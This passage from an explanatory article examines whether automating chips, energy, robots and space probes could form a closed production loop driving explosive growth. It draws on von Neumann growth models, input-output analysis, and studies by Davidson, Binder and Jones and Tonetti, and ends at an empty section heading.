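# Explosive growth from automating a few industries: chips, energy, robots and space probes

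## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. Some forecasters think that artificial intelligence could raise that rate tenfold or more. Most of them have in mind machines that can do every job a person can, but in a narrower version of the forecast, machines need only take over the industries that make computer chips, electric power, robots and, later, equipment for building in space. If those industries could together make everything they need to expand, including the machines that do the work, they would form a closed production loop, and the number of human workers would no longer limit how fast they could grow. The rest of the economy might carry on much as before. This would be partial automation, in which machines do all or nearly all the work in some activities while people still do the work in others.

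### What counts as explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP, and GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Because growth compounds, the gap between 3% and 30% is wider than it looks:

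| Growth per year | Continuous rate | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | about 1,000 times |

Growth models use the continuous rate, which treats growth as compounding at every instant. Dividing 0.69 by this rate gives the doubling time. For comparison, Davidson puts China's average growth between 1979 and 2018 at 9.5% a year, while it was catching up with technology that other countries already had. Explosive growth would mean the whole world growing three times as fast.

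### Why a fixed workforce slows growth

A factory can make the parts for another factory, but not the people to staff it. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more good laptops around the world. People get more done at first, but once nobody is left to use another one, an extra laptop adds nothing.

Economists describe the general pattern with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In a common textbook version, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (machines, buildings, power plants) and L is labor. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment doubles. If capital keeps growing this way, eventually all investment goes into replacement. After that, output per person can grow only as fast as technology improves, which has been about 2% a year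 in the richest countries since 1900.

For most of history, labor was not fixed in this sense, because more output fed more people, who then produced more output and more ideas. Davidson dates the end of that cycle to around 1880, when families in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, extra output has made people richer instead of increasing the population.

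Machines that could replace workers would bring the cycle back. Output would then be proportional to capital alone, Y = A × K, and capital would grow at the rate s × A − d, where s is the share of output that owners reinvest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year and loses 5 cents to wear. Capital then grows by less than 2% a year if owners reinvest a fifth of the output, and by 28% if they reinvest all of it.

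So automation does little in this example unless owners also reinvest more, but it gives them a reason to. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment just replaces old equipment because additional factories would have no one to run them. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses AGI to mean AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Once such AI can also run robots, additional factories become worth building.

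### From full automation to a few industries

The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version of the argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He took a standard growth model, let machine labor replace human labor, and assumed that computer prices would keep halving every two years. Before the replacement, output in the model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If enough jobs stay exclusively human to keep a fifth of labor's original weight in production, growth is slower but still explosive, with output doubling every 27 months.

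This seemingly encouraging result for partial automation depends largely on Hanson's production function, in which a scarce input slows growth but never caps it, because more of everything else can always make up for it. The main dispute is whether this holds for real human tasks.

Twenty years later Davidson reviewed growth models and economic history and put the chance that robots able to do any human task would bring explosive growth at more than one in three. He argued that if people must always do some fixed share of tasks, growth cannot keep rising, though it could still surge for a while before those tasks became the constraint. He also suggested that some fields matter more than others. If research into computer hardware and AI software keeps yielding large gains, the number of AI systems could grow faster and faster and speed up growth in other sectors. That claim about research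 in two fields is quite different from the claim that a handful of industries could build one another.

The narrower claim comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had prompted Davidson's study. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he looked for the weakest step in his own series of essays about AI and settled on full automation. AI might be able to do only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. For example, it might design experiments that it could not run, or run them and then fail to get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% would become a slow bottleneck that everything else has to wait for, and growth might speed up far less than he had predicted.

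Karnofsky largely accepted the objection, but replied that the extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough, he wrote, for AI systems to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that would build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. A feedback loop among these could bring "explosive growth in available energy, materials and computing power". He offered this as a possibility and said he had not worked out which activities machines would have to take over. In his version, AI improves the designs of these machines as well as building them, so the loop includes some research.

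Two long interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman then covered the physical side. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024) focused on how fast a machine economy can copy all its own components. Shulman also argued that computers have not produced anything like this so far because arithmetic became almost free while the other inputs it needs stayed scarce. As a result, each doubling of computing power has brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. This is Karnofsky's 1% problem with the proportions reversed, since computers did extremely well at only a small part of the work.

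In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which grew out of a project Karnofsky had started, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other industry to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. He calculated that with fully automated labor, no new technology, and production concentrated in the sectors it needs to grow, an economy could double in about a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* describes how such an economy might start. Investors would divert part of today's output into an autonomous sector, which would reinvest everything it made until it outgrew the original economy.

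### How the four industries feed one another

Chips run the AI that handles design, scheduling and steering, and the robots contain chips too. A fab, the factory that makes chips, needs precise machinery, very pure materials and a constant supply of power. The data centers where most AI chips end up also need constant power. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* allows about 12 kilowatts for each AI server and about one kilowatt for each working robot.

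The energy supply therefore has to grow along with the machines that use it. Karnofsky chose solar panels as the energy source. In a closed loop, robots mine and refine the materials for the panels, then assemble and install them.

Robots do the physical work in all of this, including building more robots. Without them the loop stalls early. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how, once there is more disembodied intelligence than anyone can use, another chip earns less than it costs to make. Robots give the extra intelligence something to do, and the chips make the robots worth having, since a mechanical arm without competent control can only repeat preprogrammed motions.

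Unlike the other industries, space probes matter mainly for how far growth could go. They hardly affect whether it starts, because the loop could run for a long time without them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries some ten thousand times the power people now use, and the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much power as that sunlight. He expects waste heat to become the hardest limit to get around on Earth.

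Karnofsky's list is also shorthand, because the industries on it need cement, bearings, transformers and machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* calculates the mix of industries that would expand fastest, and this mix leans heavily towards machinery, metals and other heavy industry. "A few industries" thus means a large part of what factories, mines and building firms do today, though it still leaves out a great deal. As Binder remarks, whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to how fast such an economy grows.

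### The argument in five premises

1. A few industries can jointly make all their own inputs. If they have to buy some part or chemical from outside, and the outside supplier grows slowly, the loop will sooner or later grow slowly too.
2. AI and robots can do the work in those industries. This covers repair, construction and transport as well as the factory floor.
3. The loop makes more than it wears out. The surplus sets the speed, and the fastest steady rate, with every bit of output reinvested, is the von Neumann growth rate.
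4. Energy, land and ore do not run out early. "Early" means before the loop has grown large enough to matter. Every exponential process on a finite planet stops eventually.
5. Someone is willing and allowed to build it. Owners have to prefer expansion to consumption for years on end, and at least one government with enough territory and industry has to permit it.

The argument needs all five, but most of them need not hold fully. Willingness is one of these, since by Binder's estimate an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Somebody does have to want the machines, though it need not be consumers. One reader of Binder's first study asked who would be buying a new car every other day. Another replied that the factories can expand without consumers, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output.

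Automation can also be incomplete, which raises the 99% question again. Binder reasons that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers replaced by machines in the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. At one doubling a year, that takes a little more than four years. By the same arithmetic, automating 99% of the work allows a hundredfold expansion.

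Moving the released workers to the remaining task is a good way to fix a shortage of workers, provided they can learn the task, but a poor way to reduce delay. Karnofsky worried about experiments that take a fixed amount of time and permits that do not arrive, and a hundred times as many people would not speed up either.

### Two neighboring arguments

The case for automating a few industries is different from the case for full automation, in which AI and robots take over all work. Economists have studied full automation in much more detail. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the models and found that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically across a wide range of assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. This gives some support to focusing on factories rather than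 laboratories, but the finding applies to an economy in which no work is left for humans. Someone arguing from a few industries still has to show that automating part of production is enough for explosive growth.

The other related idea is that AI will improve its own software. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which then find even better algorithms. According to 80,000 Hours, much depends on whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. This process could play out within months, without any new construction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore treats an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion as separate events. In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at an accelerating rate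 once machines can build more machines without human labor.

The two processes could help each other, since better software might make robots competent. But the industrial argument does not depend on runaway software, and Binder's calculations assume no new technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 conversation, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that building a second factory requires more materials and machines but no new ideas, whereas copying an algorithm does not improve it.

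### Physical growth and GDP growth

If the five premises hold, physical output, including energy, refined material, computation and machines, grows explosively. This does not guarantee that world GDP grows explosively too.

Davidson explains the difficulty with a cheese sandwich. Suppose machines can make any quantity of bread and cheese, but a person still has to put the two together. Sandwich production is then limited by how fast that person works. Economists call this a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that more of one input does not make up for too little of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the US economy and argue that such "weak links" limit explosive growth.

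In the same example, though, the bread and the cheese do pile up. The size of that pile is what matters to someone who wants to know how much steel, electricity or computing power a country could command, even if no more sandwiches get made. Karnofsky's claim was about energy, materials and computing power. Binder likewise doesn't convert his physical growth rates into GDP, because he says the growth would upend the prices he would need for the conversion.

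The physical question could be settled mostly by evidence about engineering and supply, such as how long a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it, which parts of a fab nobody can copy quickly, and how much of a mine a robot can run. GDP also depends on what people want to buy once machine-made goods are cheap, and how much of that other people still have to provide. Farming, for example, was once a very large share of the economy, and growth in farming was close to growth in general. Then machines raised its productivity enormously, people in rich countries had enough to eat, and farming shrank to such a small part of GDP that further gains barely raise the total.

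## When a group of industries can grow on its own

Whether physical output could grow explosively depends on which goods are needed to make which other goods. Economists had a theory of this long before anyone connected it to AI.

Production can be seen as a circular flow, in which, for example, steel goes into the machines that dig up the ore for more steel. Kurz (2006), in *The agents of production are the commodities themselves*, contrasts this view, which goes back to William Petty in the 17th century, with the "one-way avenue" that textbooks often describe, which starts with labor and natural resources and ends with things for people to consume. An economy grows when it reinvests its surplus, which is whatever remains of a year's output after replacing everything that production used up, including the workers' food.

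### The fastest possible growth

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast such an economy could grow. His model has a list of goods and a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others over one period. Equipment counts as both an input and an output. Stolwijk (1987), who applied the model to Bangladesh, gives the example of spinning, which turns raw cotton and a spinning wheel into yarn and a slightly older wheel. In the model, doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its output. People consume only necessities, and all other income goes back into production.

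Suppose the economy runs these processes in some mix. For each good, divide the amount made by the amount used up. The good with the lowest ratio sets the speed limit for that mix, because nobody can use more of a good than the economy has made. Some mixes have a higher speed limit than others, and the best of them gives the economy's maximum growth. In symbols, if process i uses up a_ij of good j, makes b_ij of it, and runs at intensity x_i, the expansion factor α has to satisfy

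α × Σ a_ij x_i ≤ Σ b_ij x_i for every good j.

Von Neumann proved that a largest α always exists and that the available processes determine it uniquely. It can be less than one, in which case the economy shrinks whatever anyone does.

The model also assumes that labor and natural resources can expand without limit. *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* (Kurz and Salvadori, 2004) shows that classical economists commonly assumed this about labor, because they thought growth itself would produce the workers it needed. They worried more about land. David Ricardo wrote that profits would never fall if Britain could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island" each time its capital grew. Robots would make the assumption about labor roughly true again, but they would not increase the supply of land or ore.

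The theory had few practical uses for decades, and Stolwijk remarked on how rarely anyone had applied such a celebrated model to a real economy. The data came from Wassily Leontief, who in the 1930s developed input-output tables, which record purchases between industries. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the inputs industries need per unit of output stay fairly stable over five years, but much weaker evidence that they would stay stable in an economy ten times the size with a very different mix of industries.

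### A loop with two goods

Take an economy that makes only machines and power plants. To make one machine a year, it has to keep half a machine and half a power plant busy. To make one power plant a year, it needs a whole machine and half a power plant. For simplicity, nothing wears out, production uses up no materials, and new equipment starts work at once. With 1,414 machines and 1,000 power plants, the economy can divide them like this:

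| Activity | Machines tied up | Power plants tied up | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making machines | 586 | 586 | 1,172 machines |
| Making power plants | 828 | 414 | 828 power plants |
| Total | 1,414 | 1,000 | |

The loop produces new machines and new power plants at a yearly rate equal to 83% of the existing stock of each. Both stocks therefore grow at 0.83 per year, and the loop doubles in about ten months.

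The mix comes from a matrix, a grid of numbers showing what each activity ties up:

| | To make one machine a year | To make one power plant a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power plants | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The matrix converts a list of yearly outputs into a list of the equipment needed to produce them. The two lists usually have different proportions. For example, making equal numbers of new machines and new power plants each year requires one and a half times as many machines as power plants. But for one particular mix, about 1.41 machines to each power plant, the proportions match, and the equipment is 1.21 times the yearly output. The factor 1.21 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. At its current pace, the loop would therefore take 1.21 years to make a second set of everything, and one divided by 1.21 gives its growth rate, 0.83 per year.

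Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for about 400 industries, after subtracting the materials they use up and the equipment they wear out. The eigenvalue describes a loop that already has the right mix. If the loop starts with too few power plants, some machines stand idle until the power supply catches up.

In this example, an input that ties up more resources slows growth much less than one the loop can't make for itself. If power plants tie up twice as much of everything, the eigenvalue rises to 1.78 and growth falls by a third to 0.56 per year, which is still very fast. If each power plant instead needs a special transformer from an outside firm whose output grows by 3% a year, the loop can add power plants only as fast as the firm makes transformers once it is buying all of them. Extra machines can't run without power, so the whole loop's growth slows to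 3% a year, even if transformers cost almost nothing.

### Why haircuts do not hold it back

If we add barbers to the two-good economy, they need clippers and electricity, which the loop can supply, but making machines and power plants doesn't require haircuts. The matrix gains a column for what barbers use and a row of zeros for haircuts, and its largest eigenvalue is still 1.21. Haircuts could grow by only 1% a year forever without slowing the loop. Barbers affect it only by using equipment that could have been used to make more equipment, as any other consumption does.

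The economist Piero Sraffa built this difference into his theory of prices. Roncaglia (2009), in *Basic and Non-Basic Products*, explains that Sraffa's basic products, such as electricity, enter the production of every good, directly or through other goods, while non-basic products, such as haircuts, do not. Divorce lawyers are outside the loop for the same reason, but a lawyer who gets the permit for a copper mine is inside it as long as mines need permits and machines cannot do the legal work.

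QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* calls a set of goods an independent subset if all of them can be made without any good from outside the set, which describes a closed production loop. Von Neumann excluded such subsets from his original proof by assuming that every good was an input or an output of every process, since the economy might otherwise "break up into disconnected parts". That break-up is the interesting case for the argument about a few industries. Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson dropped the assumption in 1956, which Kurz and Salvadori describe as a complication that leaves the model intact. Stolwijk explains that the model can then have several equilibrium solutions. The mathematics therefore allows a fast-growing core inside a slow economy, provided the core is independent.

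Goods that grow slowly can have odd prices in such an economy. In a mailing-list discussion of Sraffa, Ian Wright considered racehorses, which may breed more slowly than the basic industries can grow. If all industries must earn the same rate of profit, and that rate is higher than the rate at which horses can multiply, the equations give horses a negative price. One way to make sense of this is to let the price of horses rise every year relative to the price of machines, so that breeders earn from the increase what they cannot earn from foals. Slow-growing goods becoming steadily more expensive could greatly reduce GDP growth without affecting growth in the production of machines, steel or electricity.

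Which goods belong inside the loop also depends on who does the work. James Mill, whose phrase gave Kurz his title, counted workers' food as an input alongside tools and raw materials. By the same reasoning, a mine with human miners needs doctors and schools for the next generation. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, points out that robots need chips, electricity and raw materials, but not food, doctors or schools. Automation therefore speeds up the loop and also takes a large part of the economy out of it.

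### An industrial site that buys its chips

The post describes a hypothetical industrial site in Western Australia that automates mining and manufacturing and makes most of its own equipment. It still has to buy semiconductors and perhaps rare earths from the rest of the world, so its closure (the share of its inputs that it makes itself) is high but incomplete.

Suppose the site's yearly output is worth as much as its capital, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. If the site spends a share m of its output on outside inputs, it grows at a rate of (1 − m) − 0.1.

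| Share of output spent outside (m) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 year |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 years |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 7 years |

The site could move down this table even if it keeps operating in the same way. If each machine needs a fixed number of chips and chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, the price of chips rises, and if that price doubles, so does m. Even if chip prices stay the same, m can rise because the site has to pay for its chips by selling something, such as metal, to a world that grows slowly. The more metal it sells, the lower the price per ton is likely to be.

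This continues until the site grows no faster than the chip supply. If that supply grows by 3% a year and the site has no alternative, m ends up at 0.87. The site's growth falls to 3% a year, less than 80% of its initial rate, even though it started out making 80% of its inputs by value. Chips then cost a little over four times their initial price, measured in the site's own products, and the chipmakers collect almost the entire surplus.

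But if the site starts by buying 1% of the world's chips, it can grow a hundredfold before it needs all of them, which takes between six and seven years if it doubles every year. So a missing input doesn't have to stop a loop from starting, but it limits how large the loop can get before someone has to solve the shortage.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, which proposes a machine called the Autofac, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the whole economy, which it describes as the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself. A much smaller machine could copy itself using parts and materials it buys, as long as its services are worth more than those inputs cost. In the industrial site example, spending on outside inputs therefore has to stay below 90% of output, because wear uses up the other 10%.

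When an outside input runs short, the site can substitute something else for it. Sometimes redesigning the product is enough. According to the engineer's post, electric vehicle makers replace some flexible wiring, which people have to install by hand, with rigid metal conductors that can be bolted together. If a patent is the obstacle, an older design will usually do the job, though somewhat less efficiently.

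The site can also learn to make the input itself. Even inefficient production would be valuable, because it caps what the site has to pay. If the site could make chips at twice the price it originally paid, m would never need to go above 0.4 and growth would not fall below 0.5. The difficulty is getting the plant working before the shortage becomes severe. Chips are probably the hardest input to make in-house.

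The site can also help its suppliers expand by selling them cheap machinery, buildings and power. A supplier that grows this way has effectively joined the loop, whoever owns it. This works well if the supplier is short of equipment, but much less well if it is short of experienced staff or prefers not to expand.

### How large the loop has to be

The post describes the economy as a graph, with each industry linked to the industries it buys from, in which some groups of industries can grow without the rest. One reader replied that the links are so dense that separating a group is nearly impossible. Almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, they argued, so the Australian site would have to make nearly all such staples at prices comparable to those elsewhere. It would need to be as big as a large country's economy, and would then contain most sectors anyway.

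The engineer agreed that the site would be very big, but expected it to be far smaller than today's manufacturing sector, most of which serves consumers. The reader seems right about the number of industries involved, but the objection overlooks that dependence can run in one direction. Steelmakers with robot workers don't need barbers, even though barbers need steel scissors. Many links among suppliers therefore make the loop larger without adding consumer services to it. The site can also grow if its staples cost more than everyone else's, though more slowly, as it did when power plants became twice as expensive.

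Another reader asked, more usefully, how small a fully closed manufacturing loop could be if it started from today's technology. The theory does not determine the answer. Engineers have tried to measure closure for individual machine designs, but a design on paper can leave out parts a working factory would need.

### The last human tasks

The engineer was responding to a common claim that if AI takes over a share X of the economy, output can increase by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X). For X = 0.95, the limit is 20. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

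Binder's limit is also a twentyfold increase if people still have to do one task in 20. Skeptics and optimists are using the same arithmetic, but skeptics emphasize that growth eventually stops, while Binder emphasizes how much growth is possible before it does. A twentyfold increase over ten years is 35% a year, which would pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth if GDP grew that fast too.

The arithmetic assumes that every worker whose job disappears can do the remaining task. Suppose 100 people each spend a twentieth of their time on it, so that it takes up the equivalent of five full-time workers. If machines do everything else and all 100 switch to the remaining task full time, 20 times as much of it gets done. If only some of them can switch, the limit is lower:

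| Share of the freed labor that can switch | Growth before labor runs short | Yearly growth if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 times | 35% |
| Half | 10.5 times | 27% |
| A quarter | 5.75 times | 19% |
| A tenth | 2.9 times | 11% |

About two-thirds of the freed labor would have to switch to sustain 30% annual growth for ten years, but one-seventh would be enough for five years.

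How many people could switch depends on the task. A reader of the graph post objected to treating labor as a single pool, since an airline pilot cannot retrain as a pediatrician in a day and changing careers gets harder with age. Most people could probably learn within weeks to load parts into a machine. But if the remaining task takes four years to learn and the loop doubles every year, the need for trained people grows sixteenfold before the first new class graduates. Tasks that depend on decades of experience, such as diagnosing a drop in a chip factory's yield, are even harder to staff.

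It also matters where the remaining tasks are. If people still do one in 20 tasks on average, they could be doing 5% of the work in every industry, or all of the work in one of 20 equal-sized industries and none in the other 19. In the second case, the industry that still relies on people cannot grow without hiring, and if the other 19 need its product, they cannot grow for long either. It would have to hire nearly everyone who used to work in the others and train them in an unfamiliar trade. Average figures for automation can therefore make a loop look much closer to running itself than it is.

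The limit could be looser than the table suggests. The loop can also hire people from the rest of the economy, and Binder expects that more people, not fewer, might move into factories during the early boom. High pay for the last human tasks would also be a strong reason to automate them, and Binder thinks someone will probably have worked out how by the time production has grown twentyfold. The engineer accepts that the 1/(1 − X) limit holds at first but expects it to stop holding once the supply chains begin to close. These are predictions about technology, and the growth arithmetic neither supports nor undermines them. Without them, the one-in-20 argument is convincing for jobs that many people can learn quickly but weak for jobs that few people can do.

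### Conditions that evidence can check

If physical output is to grow by 30% a year, a continuous rate of 0.26, the theory implies several conditions that someone could measure:

1. **Little capital per unit of output.** If a tenth of its capital wears out each year, the loop can hold at most about 2.8 years' worth of its own output as capital.
2. **Affordable outside inputs.** In the example of the industrial site, they have to cost less than 64% of output. The relevant prices are the ones the loop would pay after growing large, which could be far above today's.
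3. **A way out for each outside input.** Substitution, in-house production or a larger supplier has to be ready before the loop outgrows the existing supply.
4. **Enough people for the least automated industry.** This requires knowing how much of its work people still do, how many others could learn it and how long the training takes.
5. **Energy, land and ore that stay affordable.** As the loop moves on to worse sites and poorer deposits, the extra equipment it needs to exploit them must not consume the surplus.

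## What growth models say about partly automated economies

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a long list of tasks and ask what happens when machines take over some of them and people keep the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this approach to AI and argued that growth may depend less on what an economy is good at than on what is essential and hard to improve. They built on William Baumol's "cost disease", in which activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have since argued separately that, because of such bottlenecks, AI will affect growth much more slowly than forecasters like Davidson think possible.

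### How tasks add up to output

The standard formula is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the economy's output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and the α's are weights that add up to one. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. When σ is zero, no amount of one task can make up for too little of another, as in Davidson's cheese sandwich.

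Within a single task, people and machines can replace each other completely. Jones and Tonetti write the output of a task as ψ_k × K + ψ_l × L, where K and L are the machines and workers a firm assigns to it, and ψ_k and ψ_l are the output per machine and per worker. The firm switches to machines as soon as they are cheaper. A robot can therefore do an electrician's work, but the wiring still has to be done however much electricity is available.

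When σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, the formula becomes Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂). Suppose the machines' task has a weight of 80% and grows at 0.30 per year, while the people's task has a weight of 20% and grows at 0.01.

| Year | Output (σ = 0.5) | Growth rate | Share of spending on the machines' task | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 48% | 3.4 |
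| 10 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 18% | 11 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 0.014 | 1% | 126 |

When σ is 0.5, or any other value below one, growth eventually settles at 1% a year, the growth rate of the task people do, however fast the machines improve. When σ is exactly one, growth stays at 0.24 forever, which is why Hanson's model could produce explosive growth even with people still doing some jobs.

As long as σ is below one, its value doesn't change the final growth rate, but it strongly affects how much output rises before growth reaches that rate. If machines could suddenly do an unlimited amount of their task, output would rise fivefold with σ at 0.5 but only twofold with σ at 0.3.

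These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If machines make 95% of tasks unlimited in an economy where people did everything, and σ is 0.3, output rises to 3.6 times its original level when the other 5% of tasks keep their old workforce, and to 72 times when everyone moves into them. The familiar limit of 1/(1 − X), which gives 20 here, assumes that everyone moves and σ is zero. Whether people can switch jobs therefore matters about as much as the elasticity does, and economists have measured it much less.

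### A ceiling on automation

In 2023 Davidson built a model in which the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power used in the largest AI training run so far, adjusted for better algorithms. Once a training run is large enough, AI can do every task. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a post from the same year, keeps this model except that automation stops permanently when it reaches a ceiling.

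| Largest share of tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output per year | How long double-digit growth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | without end |
| 95% | 71% | 47 years |
| 90% | 60% | 34 years |
| 80% | 44% | 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | never starts |

In most of these runs, double-digit growth begins in 2037 or 2038, and with a ceiling of 80% it ends in 2052. These dates depend on assumptions about AI that seemed reasonable in 2023. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, and the pattern across ceilings is more useful. Growth passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, at a ceiling somewhere between 60% and 80%. Lowering the ceiling also shortens the boom more than it lowers peak growth. Going from a ceiling of 95% to one of 80% reduces the peak by about two-fifths, but it cuts the period of double-digit growth from 47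 years to 14. Even so, 14 years of growth at 10% or more would make the economy at least 3.8 times as large.

The post also considers tasks that AI can eventually do but that need far more computing power than the rest. If a tenth of all tasks need a million times more, growth still peaks at 59%, and full automation comes nine years after double-digit growth begins, compared with five years without the difficult tasks. If half of all tasks need a billion times more, growth peaks at 37%, and full automation comes 41 years after double-digit growth begins. In some of these runs, growth peaks before full automation, while people still have work to do.

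One weakness of the ceiling is that it does not distinguish office work from physical work. A reader of the post objected that a company can replace the AI behind its legal advice with a software update, whereas a better robot might take decades to reach every car factory. In the model, an economy could reach 80% automation by automating all its paperwork and little of its mining, but that would not provide the automated physical work a robot factory needs.

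### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti used US data to measure how much past growth came from automation, then used the results to project future growth. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labor fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because replacing labor with capital includes moving whole tasks from people to machines.

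No official statistics record how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each part of the economy and estimate how far machines had taken them over by each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

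Combining this with official data on output, wages and capital, they find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 while the machines kept improving, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labor combined) would not have happened. In this framework, growth comes from automating more tasks, and improving machines at the tasks they already do adds little.

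This result depends heavily on the ChatGPT estimates. If the true rate of automation were half the estimated rate, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the "weak link" in their results. The smallest lead across sectors fell from five points in that version to about three in the March version.

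Two extreme cases illustrate the effect of weak links. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If it became infinitely productive and σ were 0.5, GDP would rise by about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18% with σ at 0.3, rise by 50% with σ at 0.5, and more than triple with σ at 0.75. These calculations assume that the former office workers stay idle. If even some of them moved to the tasks in short supply, the gains would be larger.

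For the projections, Jones and Tonetti let research improve both machines and people, and let automation speed up research. They ran the model with two different assumptions about machines:

- **Machines keep improving as they have across private business.** Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- **Machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Before 2060 incomes become infinite, which is how such models register an explosion, unless some essential tasks always need people.

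Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) later showed updated results in which growth in the computer-industry case reaches 13%. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Jones, says growth reaches that rate in 2040.

Even the slower projection implies fast growth eventually. Jones and Tonetti summarize how strongly growth feeds on itself in a number Φ. If Φ is above one, growth explodes, and if it is below one, growth settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Their estimate for private business is 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year if the population grows 1% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. The eventual rate would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 49% if it were 0.98. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, so the model is far more informative about the next few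 decades than about the eventual growth rate.

It can also show how fast automation would have to go. When capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. For income per person to grow by 30% a year (a continuous rate of 0.26), x has to be about 18%, ten times the historical rate. People's share of all tasks would then fall from 19% to about 3% in a decade.

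Bayesian Investor expects something like this to happen. The post predicts robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It claims that Jones's model should produce roughly the same growth under these assumptions. That seems right, so the two sides disagree much more about the speed of automation than about economics. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't settle how fast automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid improvement of AI on cognitive tasks, and the post largely just asserts that this will carry over to physical work.

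### Research sectors that improve one another

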